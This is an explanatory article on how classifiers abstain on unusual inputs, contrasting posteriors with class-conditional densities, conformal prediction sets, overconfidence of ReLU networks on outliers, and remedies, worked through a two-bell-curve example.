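# How classifiers abstain on unusual inputs: posteriors, class-conditional densities and prediction sets

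## Posteriors, densities and sets of labels

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, for instance a digit to a scanned character or a diagnosis to an X-ray. It learns from training data, which consists of inputs that already have labels. An ordinary classifier returns exactly one label for every input, however unusual. A smaller line of research studies classifiers that can decline to answer. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) trace most of this research to papers that C.-K. Chow published in 1957 and 1970.

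A classifier may decline to label an input for two different reasons, and *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) contrasts inputs of both kinds. Suppose a program that reads handwritten digits is given a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7. The stroke fits both classes, and no amount of further training data would settle which one the writer meant. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. If the program is instead given a picture of a shirt, which fits no class, the doubt arises because the training data contained nothing like it. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty.

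*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) similarly divides refusals into ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. Ambiguity arises where classes overlap, often because the recorded features omit what would distinguish them, or where the model is too simple for the true boundary. Novel inputs can come from a broken sensor, an attacker trying to mislead the classifier, or a change in the world since training.

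Most classifiers assign a probability to each label, so an input can be flagged as doubtful when no label has a high one. This works for the stroke but is unreliable for the shirt, because confidence only measures how far one label is ahead of the others. Two labels can be level because the input fits both well or because it fits both badly, and the confidence is the same in either case.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested this with whole datasets in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They trained networks on digits, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and then fed in images of clothing. For each image they computed the entropy of the label probabilities, which is low when one label takes nearly all of the probability and high when several share it. Ambiguous digits had high entropy. For the same image of clothing, the entropy could be anywhere from low to high across networks trained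 on the same data. The researchers also measured how densely the training images lay around each new image in the network's internal feature space. With suitable constraints on the features, this density separated the clothing from the digits, but it did not separate the ambiguous digits from the clear ones.

### Bayes' rule

The two measurements are based on two quantities that are easy to confuse because their symbols differ only in the order of x and y. The posterior, p(y|x), is the probability of label y given input x. For any x, the posteriors of all the labels sum to one. The class-conditional density, p(x|y), measures how densely the inputs of class y lie around x.

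If the input is a single number, such as a body temperature, the share of class y that falls in a short interval around x is roughly the density p(x|y) times the length of the interval. The density itself is not a probability and can be any number from zero upwards. Unlike posteriors, which sum to 1, the densities of several classes at the same x need not have any fixed sum, so they can all be tiny at once.

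Two more quantities connect them. The prior, p(y), is the share of class y among all inputs, before anyone has looked at x. The marginal density, p(x), measures how densely the inputs of all known classes together lie around x. It is the sum of the class-conditional densities, each weighted by its prior, as Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, write it. For two classes A and B:

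p(x) = p(A) · p(x|A) + p(B) · p(x|B)

Bayes' rule then gives the posterior of either label:

p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y) / p(x)

The prior can strongly affect the posterior. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, consider two classes of numbers that are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and means of −1 and 1. The class centred at −1 makes up 95% of the population. At x = 0 the two densities are equal, so the posterior of the common class equals its prior, 0.95. At x = 1, the rare class's most typical value, its density is about seven times that of the common class (0.399 against 0.054), but its posterior is only 0.28.

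In *Cautious Deep Learning*, Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019) object to the prior because, they argue, whether an input belongs in a class should not depend on how common the class is. They also object to dividing by p(x). If all the class-conditional densities at x are halved, p(x) is halved too, and the posteriors don't change. The posteriors therefore don't reflect how rare the input is, and one of them can be close to one far from all the training data. This may not matter much for a classifier that must pick one label, because when all classes are equally common, the label with the highest posterior also has the highest density. The choice between posterior and density becomes important when the classifier may return several labels or none.

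### Prediction sets and coverage

A prediction set is the set of labels that a classifier returns for one input x. With two classes, A and B, it is {A}, {B}, {A, B} or the empty set. Hechtlinger and colleagues read a large set as a sign that many labels are consistent with x, and an empty set as a sign that x does not resemble the training data. Whether a classifier's sets have these useful meanings depends on how it chooses the labels.

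Papers differ on which prediction sets count as abstaining. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count both the two-label set and the empty set as rejections, while Sadinle and colleagues point out that the older "refuse to classify" option amounts to returning every label. Guan and Tibshirani reserve the word "abstention" for the empty set. In that narrower sense, a classifier that returns {A, B} has given an ambiguous answer but has not abstained.

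The coverage of a classifier is the probability that its prediction set contains the true label. The user chooses an error level, α, which is the largest share of true labels they will accept missing, and asks for coverage of at least 1 − α, or 95% when α = 0.05. A classifier that returns every label for every input has 100% coverage but is useless, so one also looks at the average set size, the expected number of labels in a prediction set. Sadinle and colleagues call this quantity ambiguity and look for the classifier that minimizes it while meeting the coverage requirement.

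Overall coverage can hide poor coverage of a particular class. In their example with the 95% majority, a classifier could return the majority label every time and reach 95% coverage while missing every member of the rare class. Class-specific coverage, computed separately for the inputs of each class, reveals this failure.

The gap can be large in practice. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) studies software that checks portraits against the face-image standards of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. At a target of 90%, one standard method covered only 82% of noncompliant images, while a method with a separate threshold for each class covered 90%. Of the sets from the separate thresholds, 90% held one label, 4% held both and 6% were empty, so the average size was 0.98. An average below one is possible only because some sets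 are empty, and an empty set is always a miss for an input that has a correct label.

Even class-specific coverage is an average over many inputs. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of all patients. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they are right often enough for older patients. A guarantee of 95% for each individual input would be preferable. But Sadinle and colleagues cite a result that, when inputs vary continuously, a method can guarantee coverage at every x for any data distribution only by always returning every label.

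### Conformal calibration

Nobody knows the true posteriors or densities of real data. A trained classifier supplies estimates, and the estimates may be poor. Conformal prediction, a method that Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer developed from the late 1990s on, turns estimates of any quality into prediction sets with a known coverage. It needs a score: a number for an input and a candidate label that determines whether the label enters the set. An estimated posterior can serve as the score, and so can an estimated density. High scores then mean a good fit. (Many authors flip the sign, so that high scores mean a bad fit; the procedure is the same.)

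*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) presents the most common version in four steps.

1. Train the classifier on one part of the labelled data and hold another part back, say 500 examples.
2. For each held-out example, compute the score of its true label.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at a certain rank near the bottom as the threshold. The rank depends only on α and on the number of held-out examples.
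4. For a new input, compute the score of every candidate label, and put into the set each label whose score reaches the threshold.

With 99 held-out examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. If a new example comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true label is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks among all the scores, assuming no ties. The set misses the true label when that score is among the five lowest, which has a 5 in 100 chance of happening.

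The coverage guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the score. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme example of scores that are pure noise, where the sets contain random labels but just enough of them to reach the required coverage. A better score produces smaller and more informative sets at the same coverage. Running the procedure separately on the held-out examples of each class gives each label its own threshold and ensures coverage within each class.

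The one assumption, that the examples come "from the same source", is called exchangeability. It means that the held-out examples and the new one are equally likely to appear in any order. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) note in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, as do draws without replacement from a finite pool. Exchangeable examples can therefore depend on one another.

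This assumption is weak by statistical standards, but real data do violate it. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a disease classifier calibrated on scans that come half from infants and half from adults. Only 5% of patients are infants when the classifier is in use, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The coverage guarantee does not apply to outliers, which are inputs from none of the known classes. Guan and Tibshirani treat the inputs that arrive after training as a mixture of the known classes, in proportions that may have changed, and an extra class that the training data did not contain. They require coverage of 1 − α only for each known class. It is hard to see how they could require it for outliers, since coverage is the probability that the prediction set contains the true label, and an image of a shirt given to a digit classifier has no true label among the ten digits.

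So calibration limits how often inliers lose their correct label. The outlier abstention rate, the share of outliers for which the classifier returns the empty set, can be anything from 0 to 100% even when coverage is exactly at the level the user chose. The same holds when someone uses conformal calibration directly to detect outliers. In the version that Angelopoulos and Bates describe, the guarantee caps the share of clean inputs that the detector flags by mistake, while the share of outliers it flags depends on the score.

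### Two bell curves

An artificial example is small enough to work out all these quantities with a pocket calculator. The inputs are single numbers, and there are two classes. Class A follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean 0. Class B follows a normal distribution with mean 4. Both have standard deviation 1. The classes are equally common, so each prior is 0.5 and neither label has a head start of the kind that the 95% majority enjoyed. The class-conditional densities are

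p(x|A) = exp(−x²/2) / √(2π)

p(x|B) = exp(−(x − 4)²/2) / √(2π)

and the marginal density is half their sum.

The curve of class B is the curve of class A moved four units to the right. Each is 0.399 high at its centre, 0.242 one unit away, 0.054 two units away and 0.0044 three units away. About 95% of the inputs of a class lie within two units of its centre. The curves cross at x = 2, halfway between the centres, at a height of 0.054. The marginal density peaks at 0.2 over each centre and dips to 0.054 between them. Below about −3 and above about 7, both class curves are very close to zero but never reach it.

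## Why a posterior is confident about an outlier

In the running example, the point x = 10 lies six standard deviations above the centre of class B and ten above the centre of class A. About one B input in a billion falls beyond it. Yet the exact posterior of B at x = 10 is so close to one that a pocket calculator rounds it to 1.

### The marginal density cancels

Bayes' rule explains this. Write it once for B and once for A, and divide the first equation by the second. The marginal density p(x) appears in both and drops out:

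p(B|x) / p(A|x) = [p(B) / p(A)] · [p(x|B) / p(x|A)]

The left side is the odds of B against A. Since the two posteriors sum to one, the odds determine both. The priors do not depend on x, so the input affects the posteriors only through the ratio of the two class densities. Any measure of doubt computed from the posteriors alone, such as their maximum or entropy, therefore contains no information about how rare the input is.

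In the example the priors are equal, and the logarithm of the odds has a simple form:

log p(x|B) − log p(x|A) = x²/2 − (x − 4)²/2 = 4x − 8

These log-odds are 0 at the crossing point x = 2 and grow by 4 with every unit to the right, without limit.

| x | Density of A | Density of B | Posterior of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.399 | 0.9997 |
| 7 | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0044 | 1 − 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
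| 10 | 8 × 10⁻²³ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The posterior of B is higher at x = 10 than at x = 4, the most typical B input. Different priors would hardly matter, because the posterior at x = 10 would fall to one half only if class A were about 8 × 10¹³ times as common as class B.

### The class with the heaviest tail

With equal standard deviations, each class at least gets the side of the line on which its own centre lies. That stops being true when one class is more spread out. Suppose class B keeps its mean of 4 but has a standard deviation of 3. The point x = −10 is then ten units from the centre of A and fourteen from the centre of B, and the log-odds of B against A are

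10²/2 − 14²/18 − log 3 ≈ 50 − 10.9 − 1.1 = 38.0

The odds are about e³⁸, or 3 × 10¹⁶ to one, in favour of the class whose centre is farther away. Label A has the higher posterior only when x is between about −2.7 and 1.7. B has the higher posterior everywhere else, and at x = −5 it is already 0.999.

Far from all the training data, the class whose density falls off most slowly has the highest posterior. Hechtlinger and colleagues warn that with many classes, a classifier may assign most of the input space to a few of them almost arbitrarily. One standard classifier they trained on iris flowers assigned nearly all of the space to a single species.

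The true posterior need not be extreme far from the class centres, though. Cauchy distributions have a similar shape to the two bell curves, but their tails shrink only with the inverse square of the distance. If the classes follow Cauchy distributions with centres at 0 and 4 and a scale of 1, the posterior of B is 0.94 at x = 4, 0.73 at x = 10 and 0.52 at x = 100. The ratio of the densities tends to one, so the posterior approaches the prior. Which case applies depends on the tails of the classes, and a training set contains almost no examples from the tails.

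### How a fitted model extrapolates

A trained classifier has only estimates of the posteriors. Where there are no training inputs, these estimates depend on the form of the model, which is a second, separate cause of confidence on outliers.

Logistic regression, for instance, always represents the log-odds as a straight line. That form is correct when both classes have a standard deviation of 1, but not when B has a standard deviation of 3. The fitted line must still rise from left to right because B inputs are larger on average, so far enough to the left the model gives A a probability close to one, even though the true posterior there is close to one for B. Only about 1% of B inputs lie below −3, and a straight line could not bend to fit them anyway.

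Neural networks can bend, but many of them become linear again far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. The last layer of such a network computes one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

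p(k|x) = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

Only the gaps between the logits matter. With two classes, the gap is the log-odds. The argument runs as follows.

1. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The switching points divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.
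2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. The points αx form a ray that starts at the origin. The ray cannot leave a convex region and return to it later, and there are only finitely many regions, so from some α onwards it stays in one region for good.
3. In that last region, logit k equals α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k no longer change. The gap between logits k and l is α(v_k − v_l) · x plus a constant, so it grows in proportion to α.
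4. As the gaps between the highest logit and the others grow, the softmax probability of the top class tends to one.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v within a region. Two classes can then tie for the highest logit only in exceptional directions, so the result holds for almost every x. Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, unless its output is constant. A violation would affect only the region where it occurred.

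The proof does not use the training data. Which class ends up with all of the probability depends on the direction of the ray and the weights that apply in the last region, and the input need not resemble that class at all.

The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU units, but not networks with curved activation functions or layers that rescale every input to a standard size. It doesn't establish how far along the ray one has to go. It also requires inputs that can grow without bound, whereas image pixel values lie in a fixed range, here from 0 to 1.

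To see how much this last restriction matters, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the top probability reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, so the researchers moved those values back into it. At least 98.7% of the images still had a top probability above 95%.

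Networks can also be confident about outliers much closer to the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only to tell cars from trucks. Training does not reward it for learning features that would distinguish a dog from both. If the dog shares some of the features that separate trucks from cars, the network labels it a truck with high confidence.

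### Outliers on which confidence falls

Softmax confidence often falls on outliers that are ordinary images. In the experiments of Hein and colleagues, the digit network had a mean top probability of 0.99 on digits, 0.65 on clothing and 0.49 on grey photographs. The fall was smaller for the CIFAR-10 network, from 0.95 on its own test images to 0.80 on house numbers.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a regular pattern in such falls. They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on altered inputs, such as noisy photographs, sketches of the same objects, and product reviews by different customers. They measured the difference by how easily a simple second classifier could separate the altered inputs from the training data. The larger this difference was, the closer the predictions came to a constant. For an ordinary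 classifier, this constant is the share of each class in the training data. In the two-curve example, this pattern would return the posterior to 0.5 at x = 10.

Kang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks and found that training inputs produce signals that line up with the directions in which the weights are large. Signals from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so they shrink from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the constants that the network adds at each layer, which on their own produce roughly the class shares.

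This is compatible with the ReLU theorem, which concerns only inputs multiplied by a large enough factor. A signal that is weak at normal pixel values still grows under such scaling. But even at normal pixel values, the signal from an unusual input does not always weaken. Digits that the researchers had altered to mislead the network produced stronger signals than normal digits, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The same happened with a network that estimates age from photographs of faces when they added speckled noise to the photographs. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

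Most of the altered inputs in this study still belonged to a known class, as a sketch of a dog does, so the results are better evidence about unusual inliers than about outliers. Lower confidence also doesn't make a classifier abstain. Kang and colleagues gave +1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A standard classifier never abstained, while a network trained to predict these scores abstained more often as the images became less familiar.

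A classifier can abstain whenever its top probability falls below a threshold. Li and colleagues tested this with 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When they set the threshold so that 95% of inliers passed, an average of over 60% of outliers also passed across the networks and several related measures. Images of striped patterns, which are not an ImageNet class, could be separated from inliers no better than by guessing. With a language model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, more than 92% of the examples from a question-answering dataset passed.

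A classifier is less confident on many outliers than on inliers, but the confidence scores of the two groups overlap too much for a threshold to keep most inliers and remove most outliers.

### Calibration, temperature and more data

A common remedy for overconfident classifiers is to calibrate their probabilities, so that 80% of the inputs given a probability of 0.8 for a label have that label. Calibration is measured on average over inliers. The table shows the exact posterior, which is already perfectly calibrated, but there are no inliers at x = 10 to compare it with.

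Temperature scaling, a popular calibration method, divides all logits by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. In the example, T = 2 halves the log-odds at x = 10 from 32 to 16, so B's posterior is still 0.9999999, and the scaled log-odds reach 32 again at x = 18. A temperature of about 14.6 would lower the posterior at x = 10 to 0.9, but it would also lower the posterior at x = 4, the centre of class B, to 0.63. With two classes, no temperature can make the classifier less confident about the outlier than about the typical input, because dividing both log-odds by the same constant never changes their order. For the same reason, Hein and colleagues do not think an option to reject inputs with a low top probability would help, since the inputs in their theorem have a high one.

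More training data from the known classes improves the estimate where those data lie. A million more examples of class B, which has a standard deviation of 1, would include an average of only 0.001 examples beyond x = 10. Even an estimate that was exact everywhere would only reproduce the table.

More varied data can help, because a network that learns to separate more kinds of things needs more features. Li and colleagues report that large models with broad prior training detect outliers better, but that progress was slow on hard cases. Even the largest of their twelve models did not produce features that let a linear classifier, trained on examples of both, separate all outliers from inliers.

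### Training on sample outliers

Remedies that go further change the training or the model, but the classifier still reports a probability for each label. One is to train the network on sample outliers and penalize confident answers on them. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) lists the usual sources of such samples: noise, corrupted inputs, mixtures of classes, and unrelated datasets.

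A short calculation shows what this does. Let q(x) be the density of the sample outliers, K the number of classes and λ the weight of the penalty. If the training target for the outliers is an equal probability for every label, a model flexible enough to reach the optimum reports

[p(x) · p(y|x) + λ · q(x) / K] / [p(x) + λ · q(x)]

The model's output now depends on the marginal density p(x) again. Where p(x) is much larger than λ · q(x), the output is roughly the true posterior, and where it is much smaller, the output is roughly 1/K. Suppose that in the two-curve example the sample outliers are spread evenly from −20 to 20 and λ = 1. The model's probability for B then falls to 0.5 at x = 10, and from 0.9997 to 0.94 at x = 4. Beyond x = 20 there are no sample outliers, so nothing in the training keeps the confidence down.

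Experiments show the same dependence on the sample. Hein and colleagues trained networks on noise images, which they altered during training to make the network as confident as possible. For the CIFAR-10 network, the mean top probability on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes. On house numbers it fell from 0.80 to 0.26, but on photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection with other classes, it stayed at 0.76. The error on ordinary test images did not rise. The theorem still applied, but the factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

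Li and colleagues instead used real photographs as sample outliers for a CIFAR-10 network. Detection improved on most test sets with new classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. However, accuracy on altered images of the known classes fell by more than 10%. A possible reason is what *AOE* (2026) calls over-softening, in which a target of equal probabilities shrinks the gaps between all the logits. If the altered images resemble the sample outliers, their logit gaps would shrink too.

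Adding a separate class for outliers has the same problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network put bottles and cans into the extra class but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups.

### Ensembles and uncertain weights

A deep ensemble doesn't need examples of outliers for training. It averages the probabilities from several networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) explains that the networks should agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, and that this disagreement lowers the highest average probability.

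The ensemble helps only if the networks extrapolate differently. Suppose five logistic regressions in the two-curve example have log-odds that cross zero at x = 2, with slopes between 3.5 and 4.5. At x = 10 their log-odds range from 28 to 36, so each gives B a probability within 10⁻¹² of one. Disagreement between models can reveal that the data do not determine the label, but it cannot reveal that an input is rare when all the models agree on its label.

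In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many such methods on ImageNet. On images of textures and wildlife, which they treat as distant outliers, a deep ensemble and several other methods clearly outperformed a single network. They scored each input by its epistemic uncertainty, which for an ensemble means the disagreement between its members. Some evidential models, which are networks that output their own estimate of this uncertainty in a single pass, were among the worst. The single network was hard to beat at a different task, declining inliers that the network would misclassify.

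A cheaper method treats the weights themselves as uncertain. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace each fixed weight with a bell curve of plausible values and average the predictions. If the log-odds at x have mean m and variance s², the average prediction is approximately the one with log-odds

m / √(1 + (π/8) · s²)

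Far along a ray, m and s both grow in proportion to the distance, s because an error in a slope has a larger effect farther out. The two effects offset each other, so the log-odds approach a finite limit. Kristiadi and colleagues proved this for two classes and showed that treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain is enough. The method requires no retraining and does not move the boundary between the classes.

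A finite limit can still be high. In the two-curve example, if the slope has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the crossing point is fixed at x = 2, the posterior of B never exceeds about 0.998. At x = 4 it is 0.993, so the classifier is still more confident about the outlier. A larger standard deviation for the slope lowers both posteriors, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that too much uncertainty about the weights makes the network underconfident on inliers.

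More data also narrows the bell curve over the slope, which weakens the remedy. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit on the log-odds is about 64, which is no restriction in practice. Li and colleagues observed this effect with a last layer that separated aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data from these classes, the layer got worse at detecting outliers, and its performance approached that of the ordinary network.

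### Output layers that measure distance

Hein and colleagues prove the opposite of the ReLU result for radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of small bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the training points, every bump is nearly zero, so the logits are nearly equal and each label gets a probability close to 1/K.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes a recent method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), that brings this behaviour to deep networks through two changes. The first limits how much each layer can stretch or shrink distances, so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it inside the network. The second replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. This uncertainty lowers the reported probabilities.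 According to the review, SNGP detects outliers as well as a deep ensemble, with little more computation than a single network.

Meleti and Nirschl (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, measured how much SNGP helps on microscope images. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a random outlier has a lower top probability than a random inlier. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They trained networks on white blood cells and tested them on images from five other collections, two of brain tissue and one each of blood, bowel and heart tissue. An ordinary network scored between 0.39 and 0.96. It scored lowest on heart tissue, where it was usually more confident than on the blood cells it had been trained on. SNGP scored between 0.97 and 1.00. Its accuracy on blood cells was 98.1%,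 compared with 98.4% for the ordinary network.

The gains were smaller for networks trained on protein deposits in brain tissue. On bowel, heart and blood images, the score rose from 0.50–0.86 to 0.85–0.96. On a second collection of images of the same deposits, from another laboratory, both methods scored below 0.5. Those images carry the same labels as the training data, so it is debatable whether a classifier should treat them as outliers. Most of the other test images were fairly easy cases because they differed from the training data in tissue and stain. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, notes that outliers similar in appearance to the known classes are still much harder to detect and that standard tests contain too few of them.

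## Thresholding posteriors: where the sets come out empty

The oldest way to let a classifier decline is to put a threshold on its highest posterior. The best-known treatment of this rule is C.-K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a correct label has a loss of 0 and declining has a loss of c. If the classifier returns the label with the highest posterior, its expected loss is the probability that the label is wrong, which is one minus that posterior. Declining has a lower loss when this probability exceeds c, so the classifier should decline when its highest posterior is below 1 − c.

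With c = 0.2, the classifier returns a label only if the highest posterior reaches 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact value above the threshold doesn't matter. A posterior of 0.88 leads to the same answer as one of 0.96. In the two-curve example, the classifier returns A up to x = 1.65 and B from x = 2.35, and declines in between. It also returns B at x = 10, where the posterior of B is almost exactly one.

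Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the share of declined inputs changes with c. An input at the edge of the declined region would get a wrong label with probability c. If a slightly higher c makes the classifier answer another 1% of inputs, the error rate rises by about c times 1%. Adding up these increases gives the error rate without any labelled test data, but only if the posteriors are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated posteriors contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

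In 2006, Herbei and Wegkamp studied how closely a classifier learned from data can approach the rule. Denis and Hebiri (2015), in *Consistency of plug-in confidence sets for classification in semi-supervised learning*, object that the penalty for declining, c, is hard to choose and that a poor choice can make the option to decline irrelevant. With K classes, for example, the highest posterior is never below 1/K, so a classifier with c above 1 − 1/K never declines. They also object that the user can't directly control how many inputs the classifier declines.

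### The smallest sets for a given coverage

Sadinle and colleagues replace the cost with a coverage requirement and the single label with a set. Their classifier returns every label whose posterior reaches a threshold:

H(x) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ t}

Their Theorem 1 concerns overall coverage. Let t be the α-quantile of the true label's posterior, so that a share α of all inputs have a true label with a posterior below t. Among all classifiers with coverage of at least 1 − α, this one has the smallest average set size. (The theorem assumes that the true label's posterior does not equal t with positive probability. If it does, the classifier may have to break ties at random.)

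For class-specific coverage, Theorem 6 uses a separate threshold t_y for each label y, chosen so that a share α_y of the inputs of class y have a posterior for y below t_y. This again minimizes the average set size. For every label, it also minimizes the probability that the set contains the label when the label is wrong.

Both theorems follow from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about hypothesis tests. For two non-negative functions f and g, the lemma gives the region with the smallest integral of g among those where the integral of f is at least 1 − α. This region consists of the points where the ratio f/g is at least some threshold.

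For Theorem 1, a point is a pair (x, y) of an input and a label, and choosing a region means choosing the labels in the set at each x. Including label y around x adds the joint density p(y) · p(x|y) to the coverage and the marginal density p(x) to the average set size. The joint density divided by the marginal density is the posterior p(y|x). The proof compares two such regions.

1. Let C contain all pairs with a posterior of at least t, and let D be any other collection with at least the same coverage.
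2. Ignore the pairs that C and D share. The pairs found only in D must then provide at least as much coverage as the pairs found only in C.
3. A pair found only in C adds at least t units of coverage per unit of set size. A pair found only in D adds less than t.
4. The pairs found only in D therefore add at least as much to the average set size as the pairs found only in C, so D cannot have smaller sets.

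For Theorem 6, the average set size is the sum, over all labels, of the probability that the set contains the label, so we can minimize it for each label separately, with f = p(x|y) and g = p(x). The ratio f/g is now p(y|x) / p(y). Since p(y) is the same for every x, a threshold on this ratio is again a threshold on the posterior.

Lei (2016), in *Set-valued Classification with Confidence*, describes the result as one hypothesis test per label. The test for label y compares the hypothesis that x comes from class y with the alternative that it comes from another known class. Neither hypothesis covers an input from no known class.

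In the two-curve example, including label A around x = 2 adds 0.027 to the coverage and 0.054 to the average set size per unit of length. Including label B around x = 10 adds about 3 × 10⁻⁹ to each. The theorem's optimal rule ranks labels only by the ratio of coverage gained to set size added, which is about 1 for B at x = 10 and 0.5 for A at x = 2, so B has priority. The rule therefore returns a label for outliers beyond x = 10, although returning the empty set there would lose only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the coverage and barely change the average set size.

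### A gap between the bell curves

Suppose the user of the two-curve example asks for class-specific coverage of 95%. The posterior of A falls from left to right, so the classifier keeps A up to the point that 95% of A inputs lie below, which is x = 1.645. By symmetry, it keeps B from 4 − 1.645 = 2.355 upwards. The posterior of A at 1.645 is

1 / (1 + exp(4 · 1.645 − 8)) ≈ 0.805

The threshold for B is the same. Between the two cut-offs neither posterior reaches 0.805, and the set is empty.

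| x | Posterior of A | Posterior of B | Marginal density | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.20 | {A} |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.074 | {A} |
| 1.8 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.057 | empty |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.054 | empty |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.12 | {B} |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | almost 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | {B} |

About 4.1% of inliers fall into the gap and the rest get exactly one label, so the average set size is 0.959. The density of known inputs at x = 2, where the classifier abstains, is about 18 million times as high as at x = 10, where it answers.

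The gap is also where Chow's rule abstains if the penalty for abstaining is 1 − 0.805 = 0.195. With a penalty of 1 − t, the two regions match for any number of classes that share one threshold t, because the set is empty exactly when the highest posterior is below t. If abstaining counts as returning every label, the input at x = 2 gets {A, B} instead of the empty set, so it always counts as a hit rather than a miss.

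A prediction set can be empty even when one label has a posterior close to one. Sadinle and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the iris flowers, which come in three species, and required 98% coverage of each. The thresholds were 0.999 for *Iris setosa*, 0.585 for *virginica* and 0.660 for *versicolor*. A flower with a posterior of 0.99 for *setosa* would get an empty set. The *setosa* threshold is so high because the species is easy to recognize, and nearly all its members have posteriors even closer to one.

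### Thresholds that sum to at most one

A simple condition rules out empty sets altogether. If the set at x is empty, every posterior is below its threshold, p(y|x) < t_y. Add up these inequalities over all labels. The posteriors sum to one, so

1 = Σ p(y|x) < Σ t_y

The classifier can therefore return an empty set only if the thresholds sum to more than one, however unusual the input is.

In the two-curve example, the thresholds sum to 1.61. They sum to 1 when both cut-offs are at x = 2, which happens at α = 0.023. Below that error level, the regions where each label is kept overlap, so the sets around x = 2 contain both labels.

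With two classes, a classifier of this kind cannot produce both empty and two-label sets. If both posteriors reach their thresholds at some x, the thresholds sum to at most one, so at least one posterior reaches its threshold at every other x. With three classes, both kinds of set can occur. Sadinle and colleagues simulated three equally common classes in the plane, each with a bell-shaped density. At α = 0.2, the regions where each label was kept did not touch, and points between them got no label. At α = 0.1, this gap was smaller and some regions overlapped. At α = 0.05, the gap was gone and the overlaps were larger.

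At α = 0.2, the unlabelled space included points where all three posteriors were close to 1/3 and points where two were close to 1/2. These are the inputs where a set of several labels would be most appropriate.

The condition holds in data on abalones, a kind of sea snail, where the classes overlap heavily. Sadinle and colleagues predicted whether an animal was young, middle-aged or old from its sex, size and weight. At 90% coverage for each class, the thresholds were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.22, and the average set held 1.77 labels. Because the thresholds sum to 0.65, which is less than 1, no input could produce an empty set, even if the measurements came from something other than an abalone. The sets are never empty because the age groups overlap, so a non-empty set is not evidence that the input resembles an abalone.

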